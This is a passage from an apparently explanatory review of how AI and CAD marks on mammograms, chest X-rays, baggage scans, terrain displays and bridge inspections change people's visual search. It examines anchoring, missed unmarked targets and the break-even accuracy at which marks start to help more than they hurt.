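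Any examinations with cancer but misplaced highlights would be in the group counted as correct for the AI. An examination with cancer went into that group if any region scored 43 or more, even if that region was harmless and the cancer itself had no mark. The group's high average accuracy could hide drops in accuracy on a few such examinations.

### Cancers that the AI missed

In a British study carried out in 2024 and 2025, Taib and colleagues found the largest loss so far among experienced readers. The ten readers worked for the National Health Service's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They may not all have been radiologists, as news reports call them, because specially trained radiographers and other breast clinicians also read screening mammograms in Britain (*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*).

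The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product from Lunit. The AI marked every region it scored at 10 or higher out of 100. The researchers had chosen the mammograms so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 cancer-free mammograms.

| Type of mammogram | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
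|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 false alarms from the AI | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

In whole mammograms, the median reader recalled ten of the 14 missed cancers without AI and five or six with it. Among the false alarms, the median reader correctly cleared three women without AI and five or six with it. The false-alarm mammograms were clearly difficult, since experienced readers working alone wanted to recall most of these healthy women.

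All readers worked without AI first, so the order of the sessions could have affected the results. But practice or a vague memory of the images should normally improve the second reading, so neither would explain why sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points.

However, part of the fall could have occurred because readers were generally more reluctant to recall women in the second session. The table shows that recalls fell both among the cancers the AI had missed, from 71% to 39%, and among the false alarms, from 79% to 61%. In a standard signal-detection model, a reader recalls everyone whose mammogram looks more suspicious than some threshold. If that threshold rose enough to explain the drop among the false alarms, recalls among the missed cancers would fall from 71% to about 51%. Something specific to the missed cancers would have to explain the other roughly 12 points of the 32-point fall.

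This calculation is rough because it uses medians from ten readers and assumes that the threshold rose equally for both kinds of mammogram. A second group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have shown whether session order had such an effect.

The AI itself could also have made the readers less willing to recall women. Even marks on harmless regions could have had this effect, because they came with scores, many of which could have been low. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers had marked a region for recall without AI, but only two did with it. A reader who was already worried about a region could take a score of 35 out of 100 as a sign that it was probably harmless.

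The readers also spent longer on mammograms with more marks. According to AuntMinnie, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with at least four. The readers seem to have added time to check the marks rather than taking all of that time from the rest of the image, although mammograms with many marks may also be harder to read.

### A small change in gaze

The eye-tracking results look too small to explain so many missed cancers. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without, a drop of about 6%. If the chance of finding a cancer were proportional to the fixation rate, sensitivity would have fallen from 71% to about 66%, but it fell to 39%.

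The fixation rate is a poor measure of how much people searched, though. A rate so far below the usual three or four a second suggests that the researchers counted only some fixations, such as long pauses or pauses within particular regions. The rate also doesn't reflect how long the search lasted. If a reader makes 0.47 fixations a second for 30 seconds without AI and 0.44 a second for 20 seconds with it, the number of fixations falls from about 14 to about nine, while the rate hardly changes.

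The readers may instead have searched almost as thoroughly as before and looked at the cancers, but dismissed them because the AI had not marked them. Those would be decision errors, and the reported results cannot distinguish them from search errors.

Accounts of the study disagree about which cases produced a second eye-tracking result, a drop in average fixation length from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds with AI. AuntMinnie reports it for the cancers the AI had missed, and Pesapane similarly writes that readers dwelled for less time on cases with cancer. But in their abstract, Taib and colleagues place the shorter fixations in the false-alarm cases. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, does the same and quotes the researchers' explanation, "a quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks. The researchers' own account should take precedence. That leaves the 6%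 drop in fixation rate as the only evidence that readers searched less for the missed cancers, which is less evidence than Pesapane's claim of a contracted search suggests.

The researchers found no change in fixations when the AI was right. Gommers and her colleagues, by contrast, found that radiologists looked at cancers a second longer with an AI that was usually right. The two teams used different measures, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

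### Marks elsewhere, or none at all?

The British readers' error would appear to be reassurance by absence if the AI put no marks on the mammograms with missed cancers, and anchoring if it marked a harmless spot instead. The abstract does not separate the 14 cancers into these two groups. Hall quotes the researchers as saying that the AI "failed to highlight the correct area", which could describe either case.

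With a threshold as low as 10, the AI seems quite likely to have placed marks elsewhere. We cannot estimate how many from the share of cancer-free mammograms with false alarms, because the researchers deliberately selected those cases. Hall takes the study as a warning to readers to keep searching thoroughly when the AI flags nothing. The advice is sensible, but the reported results do not show that a lack of AI marks caused the misses.

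The study is therefore good evidence that experienced readers miss more of the cancers an AI has missed, but weak evidence about why. The researchers could learn more from their existing data by comparing missed cancers that had a stray mark with those that had none, and by checking whether time spent on the stray marks reduced the time readers spent looking at the cancer.

The readers had little previous experience with this kind of AI, so years of habit cannot explain the loss. In an editorial that Hall summarises, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser worries that radiologists who have become used to an AI that works well may not notice when a software update makes it worse.

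### Misplaced boxes on chest X-rays

Matsumoto and colleagues' study of chest X-rays did include 12 with highlights known to be misplaced. The researchers did not analyse gaze on those 12, but they recorded whether their three radiologists judged them correctly. The published table pools some groups, but subtracting the other lesions from each radiologist's total gives the number of correct answers for these 12. The table below compares those numbers with the results for two other groups of 12.

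| Correct answers out of 12 | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, box elsewhere: with boxes | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Same X-rays without boxes | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Lesion, no box: session with boxes | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Same X-rays, session without boxes | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| No lesion, false box: with boxes | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| Same X-rays without boxes | 12 | 7 | 12 |

Together, the three radiologists were right in 15 of 36 readings with a misplaced box and in 21 of 36 readings of the same X-rays without one. The whole drop came from Radiologist 2, who went from eight correct answers to none. The other two did slightly better with the misplaced boxes.

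Radiologist 2 seems to have mostly followed the AI's suggestions, accepting the boxes without checking them and neglecting the rest of the X-ray. On X-rays without a lesion, this radiologist accepted eight of the 12 false boxes. When an X-ray had no box, Radiologist 2 missed ten of 12 lesions, compared with four in the session without boxes. Radiologist 2 also correctly cleared 47 of the 48 lesion-free X-rays that had no box, compared with 31 in the session without boxes.

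This radiologist was also the fastest, with a median of 5.2 seconds on the correctly marked X-rays, compared with 14.6 and 13.2 seconds for the other two. That left little time for an independent search. Yet even Radiologist 2 covered more of the lungs with correct boxes (a median of 53%) than without them (47%), so greater coverage on well-marked images does not protect against errors on badly marked ones.

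The other two radiologists show no sign of anchoring, but 24 readings are too few to rule it out. An increase of 25 percentage points, as in the second chocolate experiment, would mean about six more misses in 24 readings, and chance differences between two sessions could easily hide a smaller increase. The chest X-ray results also show how an average can mislead. A group's misses may rise because everyone searches a little less or because one person in three relies almost completely on the AI, and these problems would need different remedies.

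### Did doctors look less because of the marks?

The results of the three eye-tracking studies seem to conflict on how AI affects the search. With AI, radiologists looked at less of the image in the Dutch study but more of it in the Japanese one. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the task and the type of image. The displays also differed. The Japanese radiologists saw boxes from the start, while the Dutch ones first saw a risk category and had to click to see the marks.

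The order of the sessions could also explain the difference. Within each study, everyone did the two sessions in the same order, and in all three studies people looked less in the second session, whether or not that session had the AI.

| Study | First session | Second session | Measure that was lower in the second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | Without AI | With AI | Coverage of the breast |
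| Taib and colleagues | Without AI | With AI | Fixation rate on cancers the AI missed |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | With simulated AI | Without | Coverage of the lungs |

Practice and familiarity with the images could produce all three results even if the marks had no effect on coverage. The Dutch team could not vary the order because it reused unaided readings from an earlier study. It notes that other studies of AI in mammography have alternated the order and still found better accuracy. Those studies support the gain in accuracy but provide little evidence about coverage.

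Reading order alone cannot explain some of the changes. Radiologists looked longer at lesions with AI in both the Dutch and the Japanese study, even though they read with AI second in one and first in the other. With AI, the Dutch radiologists also sped up on low-risk examinations and slowed down on medium-high-risk ones, whereas practice should have made them faster on both. There is therefore stronger evidence that AI makes doctors look longer at a correctly marked lesion than that it makes them search the rest of the image less.

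### From test sets to screening

Cancer was much more common in the mammography studies than in ordinary screening. Half of the women in Gommers's sets and two-thirds of those in Taib's had it. Gommers reports that radiologists in the Dutch screening programme found cancer in 0.72% of the women they screened in 2024. Her readers knew that cancers were more common than usual in the first study, but not how common.

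This difference could lead test sets to understate the harm. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and in Drew's artificial screening task, misplaced marks also did more harm when targets were rare. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, summarises an editorial in which Jeremy Wolfe notes that about 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer. Even if an AI safely removed half of the mammograms from radiologists' workload, the share among the rest would rise only to 0.8%. Wolfe asks whether AI makes radiologists behave as if cancer were much more common than it is.

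Test sets can also overstate the harm. The AI in Taib's study missed 35% of the cancers because the researchers had selected cases it missed, and readers would have fewer chances to be misled by an AI that missed fewer. In ordinary screening, radiologists can usually compare a mammogram with earlier ones, and a change may draw their attention to a cancer the AI left unmarked. The Dutch readers in the first study could not make this comparison.

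A large randomised trial is reassuring about the overall effect. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that researchers assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two readers judge each mammogram without AI. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (about 93). The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

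If AI marks often made doctors miss cancers they would otherwise have found, and nothing offset those misses, interval cancers should have become more common. But the trial compared two complete screening procedures, so it cannot isolate the effect of the marks. As in the older population studies of CAD, a good average result could also hide an increase in missed cancers among those the AI did not mark.

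Such losses would be hard to see in the number of interval cancers, because many of these cancers were not visible at the previous screening. Gommers cites estimates that readers had overlooked or misjudged visible signs in only 14% to 35% of them. In the AI group, that would be about 11 to 29 women. To look for anchoring, researchers would have to check those women's screening mammograms and count how many had a mark on a harmless region and none on the cancer. They would also need readers to judge the same mammograms without marks, since a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed may have been very hard to see.

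## Evidence from baggage, terrain, surgery and bridges

Radiologists reading screening mammograms look for one disease in still images that fit on a screen. Soldiers, airport screeners, surgeons and bridge inspectors may have to watch for several kinds of danger, sometimes in scenes too wide to see at once. Computers mark possible targets for them too, and researchers have found that people miss unmarked targets in several of these jobs. This evidence is more limited than the evidence from medical X-rays, since most of it consists of counts of missed targets, with no record of where people looked.

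### Attentional tunnelling

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the neglect of unmarked targets attentional tunnelling. The concern goes back to the early development of head-up displays, which show pilots flight information in their view of the outside world. Researchers noticed that pilots sometimes failed to attend to both the symbols and the world beyond them. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) cites a later meta-analysis that found a similar trade-off. Symbols that lined up with things outside helped pilots but made them worse at detecting events the display did not show.

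Müller and colleagues use the term for cases where a harmless spot is marked and people miss a target elsewhere, which is the same as anchoring on a highlight. Other researchers also use it for cases where the mark is correct and people miss a second, unmarked object. This wider use overlaps with satisfaction of search, because a person who misses a bomb near a marked tank has already found one target.

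The term describes what people miss but not why. In her doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) suggests that the cause may be attentional scaling, in which people spread their attention over a wide area or concentrate it on a small one. A rescue team in a helicopter, for example, scans a whole hillside for a lost hiker until somebody spots a backpack, then concentrates on the ground around it. A mark could make people concentrate on one place before they have seen anything there. Krupinski's circles seemed to do this within a few degrees of visual angle on an X-ray, and Warden applies the idea to whole landscapes.

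In wide scenes, inspection also narrows because people can't see the whole scene at once. A person's field of view spans only about 200°, so anyone who turns to follow an arrow in a scene that wraps 270° around them has at least 70° out of sight. On a mammogram, by contrast, the unmarked regions remain somewhere in the radiologist's field of view.

### A nuclear device among the tanks

The terrain experiments began with *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998). Sixteen participants, eight military and eight civilian, sat in a small room with hilly terrain displayed on its walls and searched the terrain for land mines and for camouflaged tanks and soldiers. In about one trial in ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, and the researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

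The researchers used special glasses to simulate a helmet-mounted display. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the land mines, and turned into a target frame once the object came into view. Soldiers and nuclear devices never had an arrow. Each nuclear device appeared with an ordinary target, so the researchers could compare how often people noticed the device when that target had an arrow and when it didn't.

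The arrows helped people find the ordinary targets but drew their attention away from the device. The researchers gave the device a higher contrast with the background than the other targets, so poor visibility does not explain this. The device was also rare, and its high priority did not make up for that. Participants were more likely to detect the targets they expected, whatever their importance.

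The design leaves some doubt about whether the arrows narrowed the search. Participants reported only one object per trial, so whatever they found first could end the search. Suppose that without an arrow, a participant is equally likely to find the tank or the nuclear device first, and so reports the device half of the time. If an arrow leads them to the tank first nine times out of ten, they will report the device only once in ten, even if they search just as thoroughly until they find the tank. Participants who followed the instructions strictly would have had to search the entire terrain for a nuclear device before reporting a tank, and they would have found none in nine trials out of ten.

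The equipment tracked participants' heads but not their eyes, so it could record how often a target passed through someone's field of view but not whether they looked at it. The misses could therefore be search errors, recognition errors or the result of finding the tank first.

The position of the symbols also mattered. In one version, the frame settled on the target and moved with it as the participant turned. In the other, the symbols stayed at a fixed place on the display. People noticed the nuclear device more often with the frame on the target, perhaps because they had more attention to spare when they did not have to work out where a fixed symbol was pointing. So a mark that is easy to follow does not necessarily cause more tunnelling.

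In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens then varied the marks' reliability, making them correct either always or 75% of the time. Sixteen military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, some of which were marked. The marks again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, but both effects were weaker when the marks were less reliable.

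Yeh's thesis, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), and a conference paper by Yeh and Wickens (2000), *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, report the same pattern. All three accounts probably describe one experiment, so they should count as one finding. The researchers used the objects people detected to infer where their attention went.

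People may have noticed more unexpected objects because they had to look around more to find the ordinary ones. If so, unreliable marks gave them more chances to come across a rare danger but did not make them more alert to it.

More realistic terrain also made people rely more on the marks when the marks were reliable, although the realism did not affect whether a mark was correct.

Maltz and Shinar (2003) also studied marks in natural terrain, where targets were camouflaged. According to Müller and colleagues, they found that people relied more on marks that were usually reliable, and that this led to wrong decisions when an occasional mark was wrong. Some of these errors were false reports of a target at a marked spot. When the search was harder, correct marks helped more and misplaced marks did more harm. The study measured performance rather than gaze, so it shows how reliance changed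 people's answers but not how it changed their search.

### A location or a general alarm

In baggage screening, researchers can separate the effect of showing a location from the effect of giving a warning. Some software draws a mark around a suspicious object in the X-ray of a bag (a direct cue), while other software only warns that the bag may contain one (an indirect cue).

A formula that Warden and colleagues use for visual search shows what a mark adds. If people check objects one by one until they find the target, the average search time is approximately

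*ST* = *a* + *nT* ÷ 2

Here *n* is the number of objects, *T* is the time needed to reject one, and *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because people find the target about halfway through on average. A correct mark leaves only one object to inspect, so the time falls to *a* + *T*.

Suppose a bag contains 20 objects and a screener takes 0.4 seconds to reject each one. Without help, she needs about four seconds plus *a* to find a weapon. A correct mark cuts the four seconds to 0.4. A general alarm leaves her just as many objects to check, so the search still takes about four seconds. The alarm can only change how long she is willing to continue and how much evidence she needs. The formula is a simplification, because people skip some objects and look at others twice.

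Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) compared direct and indirect cues. According to Müller and colleagues' summary, direct cues helped people detect marked targets but made them miss unmarked ones. Indirect cues did not always improve detection, because people kept searching for targets themselves. This reduced some of the alarm's benefit but kept them from depending on one location.

Chavaillaz and other researchers (2018) made the same comparison. Performance tended to be better with highly reliable direct cues than with indirect cues or none, but less reliable direct cues might bring no benefit. A mark can therefore lose its advantage over a general alarm well before its errors become obvious to the user.

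Boskemper and others (2022) found that reliable general alarms could improve detection in simulated baggage screening, but that people often contradicted correct ones. A screener who is told that a bag probably contains a weapon but can't find it may decide that the alarm was false. Participants in the chocolate experiments did much the same when they were given only a verdict. Replacing a mark with an alarm may reduce neglect of the rest of the image, but people must then find the target themselves.

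A study of professional screeners by Huegli and other researchers (2020) and an earlier study by Hättenschwiler and others suggest that marks help most when unaided performance is poor, either because the target is hard to distinguish from harmless objects or because the searcher has less experience. Bare explosives are difficult to recognise because they can look like harmless organic material in an X-ray. A screener who could not have recognised the explosive unaided has good reason to rely on the mark, but is also less able to notice when the software has missed an explosive.

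Müller and colleagues knew of no earlier study of direct cues that had used eye tracking to examine the search outside the marked area. They had overlooked Drew's 2012 letter experiments, which did this. But their criticism applies to the baggage studies, because researchers cannot separate search errors from decision errors using screeners' answers alone.

### Overlays and augmented reality

In endoscopic surgery, a camera inside the body supplies the surgeon's view, and software can lay guidance over the picture. Dixon and colleagues (2013) tested how such overlays affect attention. Müller and colleagues list this study with those on baggage and terrain as finding that people detected marked targets more accurately but missed more unmarked ones. The evidence for tunnelling again came from missed targets rather than from measuring where people looked. The study extends the effect to a moving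 image of a living body, where a hazard can appear after the software has drawn its marks.

A transparent augmented reality headset places symbols over the real world as its wearer looks around. Warden and colleagues put 48 objects built from coloured toy blocks around a room, spread over 180° and at three heights. On each trial, one of 56 psychology students studied a picture of an object for five seconds, then looked for it while wearing a headset with a display 43° wide.

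The students searched without help and with three kinds of cue. A green arrow pointed towards the object and became a circle when they looked at it, a small map showed its position in the room, and an icon kept its picture in view without giving a location. For half the students, every cue was correct. For the other half, 17% were wrong, and the researchers warned them that this could happen.

On the trials with wrong cues, the object from the picture was not in the room. The arrow and map pointed to a look-alike that differed in two respects, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to select a plain blue object that meant "not present".

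| | Arrow | Icon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the cue was right | 89% | 80% |
| Correct answers when the cue was wrong | 13% | 43% |
| Average time when people followed a wrong cue | 11.3 s | 37.6 s |
| Average time when people overruled a wrong cue | 41.0 s | 52.1 s |

The paper also gives the icon's 43% as 57%. But students overruled only 23% of wrong cues across all three types. If they had overruled 57% of the icon's wrong cues, they would have overruled almost none of the map's, yet the map did about as well as the arrow.

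When the arrow was right, it was the fastest and most accurate aid. It saved about ten seconds compared with searching unaided, while the icon made people slower. People with the arrow nearly always accepted the look-alike when the arrow was wrong. Warden and her co-authors attribute most of these errors to automation bias. Some students would have confused the two objects anyway, since unaided accuracy was only 65%. That baseline is rough because it comes mostly from trials in which the object was in the room.

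These results concern people accepting a wrong mark. The room contained no target, so nobody could have overlooked an unmarked one. Inexperienced readers made a similar mistake when they accepted a marked blood vessel as an aneurysm.

Response times suggest that people also searched less. The researchers estimated that checking each object takes 0.4 seconds, so checking all 48 would take 19 seconds, plus the time to respond. Students who followed a wrong arrow answered after 11 seconds on average, so most of them cannot have checked every object for a better match. The headset registered which object a student was looking at so that the student could select it, but the researchers did not analyse gaze during the search.

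Unlike the students in this experiment, participants in Warden's dissertation could miss an unmarked target. In three experiments, they looked for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and for a less expected but more important target that was never cued. They searched a wide desktop display, a room seen through a headset, and a moving scene in virtual reality. Cues improved the search in all three, but people often followed wrong cues.

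Evidence of tunnelling was weaker. Warden reports only a trend towards missing the important target, and she inferred tunnelling from detection rather than gaze. Acceptance of wrong marks therefore seems a more robust finding in these settings than neglect of unmarked targets. Her experiments also combined a cue for general direction with one for exact location. Together they helped most when targets lay outside the headset's field of view, and made people only slightly more likely to follow a wrong cue.

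### Bridges and aircraft engines

Bridge inspectors search a wide scene for damage that can be as small as a hairline crack. In *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, Dalilian and Nembhard (2024) asked participants to inspect a simulated bridge with a drone, once with an AI that was 80% accurate and once without AI. They recorded gaze along with other biometric and behavioural data. They found that gaze patterns, scanning efficiency and vigilance could all influence performance, and identified ways of looking that were associated with a higher chance of missing damage in each condition.

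This is direct evidence that inspectors' gaze is related to their misses, but not yet evidence of anchoring, because a link within each condition does not show that the AI made inspectors search the unmarked parts less.

Jimenez Gil, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Gaze-based Behavioral Segmentation and Temporal Representation for Bridge Inspection*, point out a limitation of the simulator that Dalilian used, which placed cracks at random, whereas real cracks tend to follow the stresses on a structure. Experienced inspectors therefore could not search as they normally would, using their knowledge of where bridges fail. Marks may have more influence when people have no other reason to prefer one place over another, so the simulator could overstate how much marks influence experts.

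An inspector piloting a drone has to divide her attention between navigating and assessing, and she cannot see a crack until the camera faces it. If an AI leads her to fly towards a marked beam and skip the next one, a coverage figure based only on what appeared on her screen will not show that she skipped it. *Empirical investigation of biometric and behavioral indicators of human performance* (2024), Dalilian's thesis, combines brain activity, eye movements and controller input to predict when an inspector is likely to miss a crack. Such a system could warn that an inspection is going badly without identifying the AI's mark as the cause.

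Jimenez Gil and colleagues recorded gaze and movement in their own virtual bridge, without AI marks. Their software projects each line of sight onto the three-dimensional model and sorts the inspection into periods of broad scanning, close examination and navigation. It also maps the places people return to. Researchers could run the same inspection with and without marks to test whether people cut short the broad scanning, keep returning to marked places, or never bring parts of the bridge into view.

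That broad scan seems to be part of expertise. Jimenez Gil's team describes work by Aust and others in which experienced inspectors of aircraft engine blades looked over the whole blade before searching it in detail, while inexperienced ones were more easily drawn to conspicuous distractions. In quality control, Ulutas and others found the same progression from overview to detailed search. These studies measured gaze but did not test AI marks. They suggest that marks shown from the start could harm experts by interrupting their overview, and novices by adding another conspicuous distraction.

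Some designers want inspectors to search less. *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* proposes crack-marking software that would shift inspectors' attention "from exhaustive search to prioritized verification". In tests, the software rarely missed continuous cracks, and its false marks were mostly short segments. Checking those segments takes time but is safer than missing a crack. But the plan depends on the software missing cracks just as rarely on other bridges, because an inspector who only checks marks is unlikely to find the cracks it misses.

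Caltrans, California's transport department, describes a project to give bridge inspectors AI damage detection on headsets and tablets. The system might let inspectors look for fatigue cracks from beyond arm's length of the steel if it were combined with drones and federal rules changed. Inspectors would then depend on the camera as well as the AI's marks, and tests of the system should include cracks that the software has missed.

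### How the tasks differ

| Task | What makes the search difficult | Searchers | Evidence about gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain, Yeh and colleagues (1998) | Camouflage and a very wide scene | Eight military, eight civilian | Head position only |
| Terrain, Yeh and Wickens (2001) | Camouflage | 16 military personnel | Inferred from misses |
| Baggage X-rays | Clutter and objects at unusual angles | Professional screeners and less experienced people | Inferred from misses |
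| Room with a headset, Warden and colleagues | 48 similar objects around the searcher | Students | Used for selecting objects, not analysed |
| Virtual bridge, Dalilian and Nembhard | Cracks at random locations | People piloting a drone | Recorded |

Clutter makes marks more useful, but anchoring also happens without it. In the chocolate experiments, people neglected the unmarked parts of the uniform moulds too. Clutter probably has more effect on what people do at the marked spot, because the look-alikes in a suitcase or in Warden's room of toy blocks make a wrong mark easier to accept.

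The effect of time pressure is hard to isolate. Warden and colleagues told their students to be quick and accurate, yet those who overruled a wrong arrow took 41 seconds. The others had time to check but didn't use it, so people can follow a wrong mark even without a short deadline. Real deadlines may still make the problem worse, because a driver or pilot may not have half a minute to test a mark.

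The effect of stopping after one find depends on how many targets a person can report. In the 1998 terrain experiment, people could report only one object, so those who reported the tank could not also report the nuclear device. A bridge inspector who confirms a marked crack still has the rest of the structure to inspect. That duty may keep her from ending the whole inspection early, but she could still examine the rest of the cracked beam too quickly.

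Training seems to reduce people's need for marks more reliably than it prevents tunnelling. Less experienced baggage screeners gained more from the marks, but the participants who overlooked unexpected targets in the 2001 terrain experiment were all military personnel. In the 1998 experiment, military participants remembered the positions of targets more accurately than civilians did, but only for targets they had found.

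## When the losses outweigh the gains

Whether AI marks help people find more targets overall depends on the gain on marked targets, the loss on unmarked ones, and how many targets the AI marks. A short formula combines these to give the accuracy an AI needs for its marks to do more good than harm.

### The break-even point

Let *s* be the share of targets that the AI marks. If people find a share *M* of the marked targets and a share *N* of the unmarked ones, their sensitivity with the AI is

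*A* = *sM* + (1 − *s*)*N*

Marks raise sensitivity if *A* is higher than *U*, the share of targets that people find without marks. The two are equal when *s* has the value

*s*₀ = (*U* − *N*) ÷ (*M* − *N*)

The top of this fraction is the loss on unmarked targets, and the bottom is that loss plus the gain on marked ones.

In the first letter experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), observers found 97% of the marked Ts and 56% of the unmarked ones, while observers without marks found 81%. Detection was therefore 16 percentage points higher for marked Ts and 25 points lower for unmarked ones, so at these rates the marks raise overall detection only if the AI marks more than 25 ÷ 41, or about 61%, of the Ts. The simulated AI marked 75%, and observers using it found about 87% of all the Ts. If it had marked only half and the other rates had stayed the same, they would have found 76.5%,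 fewer than observers found without marks.

The 61% break-even point is a rough estimate because each group had only about a dozen people. It would be 48% if the true loss was 15 points and 69% if it was 35 points.

The second chocolate experiment by Müller and colleagues allows a similar calculation for the faulty moulds that the AI had correctly classed as faulty. A box on the fault cut the error rate by 30.8 points, and a misplaced box raised it by 24.8 points. If *m* is the share of boxes that are misplaced, the boxes reduce errors as long as

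24.8*m* < 30.8(1 − *m*)

which holds until *m* reaches about 55%. Only 18% of the boxes on these moulds were misplaced, and errors fell from 32% to 11%.

So less than half of the boxes on the chocolate had to be right, while 61% of the targets in the letter experiment had to be marked. One reason is that the faults in the chocolate were harder to find than the letters. People who had only the verdict missed about a third of the faults, so a correct box could help a lot. Observers without marks found 81% of the Ts, so marks could add at most 19 points.

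Harder targets do not always shift the balance, though. In the first chocolate experiment, where many of the faults were easy to see, correct boxes reduced errors by 14.3 points and misplaced ones raised them by 10.2. Both effects were more than twice as large in the second experiment, so the share of misplaced boxes at which losses cancel out gains barely changed, from 58% to 55%. Povyakalo and others reported a similar pattern in 2004, which Müller and colleagues summarise by saying that marks help more in difficult tasks but also make people miss more targets elsewhere.

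*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) cites a review by Wickens and Dixon of automated aids in general, which found that people did worse with an aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70%. Reliability differs from the share of targets marked, so this finding supports the general idea of a threshold but not the 61% figure.

### If people search less as the AI improves

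The calculation for the letter experiment assumes that people would find 56% of the unmarked targets no matter how good the AI was. This assumption is weak because a better AI gives people more reason to skip the rest of the image. In the 2024 experiment by Moher's group, people missed more of the Ts outside the circle when the circles were usually right than when they were usually wrong.

Neglect also varies for other reasons. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a strong warning about the marks reduced errors from misplaced ones. In the second letter experiment of 2012, the marks did not significantly hinder the search for unmarked targets, but they did not help either, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation*.

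The table below shows aided sensitivity at three levels of neglect, with the detection rate for marked targets held at 97%. The aid improves sensitivity only where it exceeds the unaided 81%.

| Share of targets marked | People find 56% of unmarked targets | People find 30% | People find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 81% | 70% | 58% |
| 75% | 87% | 80% | 73% |
| 90% | 93% | 90% | 87% |
| Break-even point | 61% | 76% | 84% |

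When the AI marks 75% of the targets, the whole benefit disappears if people find only 30% of the unmarked ones. People can also cancel out an improvement in the AI by searching less outside the marks. If a new version marks 90% of the targets instead of 75%, and people respond by not searching outside the marks at all, sensitivity stays at 87%, even though the AI misses fewer than half as many targets as before.

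If the AI marks more than 84% of the targets, its marks raise average sensitivity even if people find none of the unmarked ones. A higher average with such an AI therefore doesn't show that people are still searching the rest of the image.

### Who loses when the average rises

At the rates in the letter experiment, when an AI marks 75 of every 100 targets, people find 12 more of those 75 and about six fewer of the other 25. Total misses fall from 19 to about 13. But misses among the 25 targets the AI overlooks rise from about five to 11, so most of the targets people still miss are ones the AI missed too.

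Real software tends to miss particular kinds of target, so the loss is concentrated in those kinds rather than spread thinly over all of them. Kunar and colleagues cite studies in which CAD marked from 57% to 85% of cancers, depending on the type of cancer and how suspicious it looked. The low figure comes from a study of amorphous calcifications, faint specks of calcium without a clear shape. If the rates from the letter experiment applied to mammograms, sensitivity with marks would be 91% for the type the software marks most often and 79% for the type it marks least often, compared with 81% for both without marks.

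In a more extreme case, average sensitivity can rise while sensitivity to one kind of tumour falls sharply. Suppose that an AI marks every tumour except those of one kind, which make up a tenth of the total, and that radiologists working alone find all kinds equally often. With the AI, overall sensitivity rises from 81% to 93%, but for the unmarked kind it falls from 81% to 56%, so a patient with such a tumour is more than twice as likely to have it missed. The AI will probably overlook the tumour again at her next screening. A test on 100 cancers would include about ten of this kind, and radiologists would miss two or three more of them with the AI than without it, a difference that would look like chance.

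A second reader protects less than usual if both readers see the same marks. If two readers each independently miss 19% of such tumours, both will miss the same tumour about 4% of the time, and this rises to 19% if each misses 44%.

An average also gives every miss equal weight. In the letter experiment, the gain on marked targets was about twice the loss on unmarked ones. If the targets an AI fails to mark were on average twice as dangerous as those it marks, the same marks would do slightly more harm than good.

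The average also depends on the mix of images in the test. Over all the images in the second chocolate experiment, boxes roughly halved the error rate. When Müller and colleagues gave equal weight to the five kinds of AI output, from correct marks to false alarms, the error rate was 23.5% without boxes and 23.2% with them. The benefit will therefore look large if a company tests its AI mostly on images where the marks are right, and may disappear if a researcher selects the AI's mistakes.

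### When targets are rare

Prevalence, the share of images that contain a target, can change all three detection rates, even though it does not appear in the formula. In an experiment by Wolfe and others, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in 100 did. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) explains that people miss more targets when they rarely find any because they stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one.

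The evidence from professionals is mixed. Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer to the normal work of a screening service over six months. The readers missed about 30% of the cancers, a higher rate than when cancers were common. Gur and colleagues, however, found that prevalence had little effect on how well readers detected several kinds of abnormality.

To test how marks affect the search for rare targets, Kunar and colleagues ran five laboratory experiments, each with 24 people who had no training in radiology. The researchers pasted images of tumours onto normal mammograms and marked the images themselves with red boxes. In the first two experiments, participants looked for one cancer that they had studied beforehand. The first experiment had no marks. In the second, 60% of the cancers had a box around them, 20% had a box elsewhere on the image, and 20% had no box.

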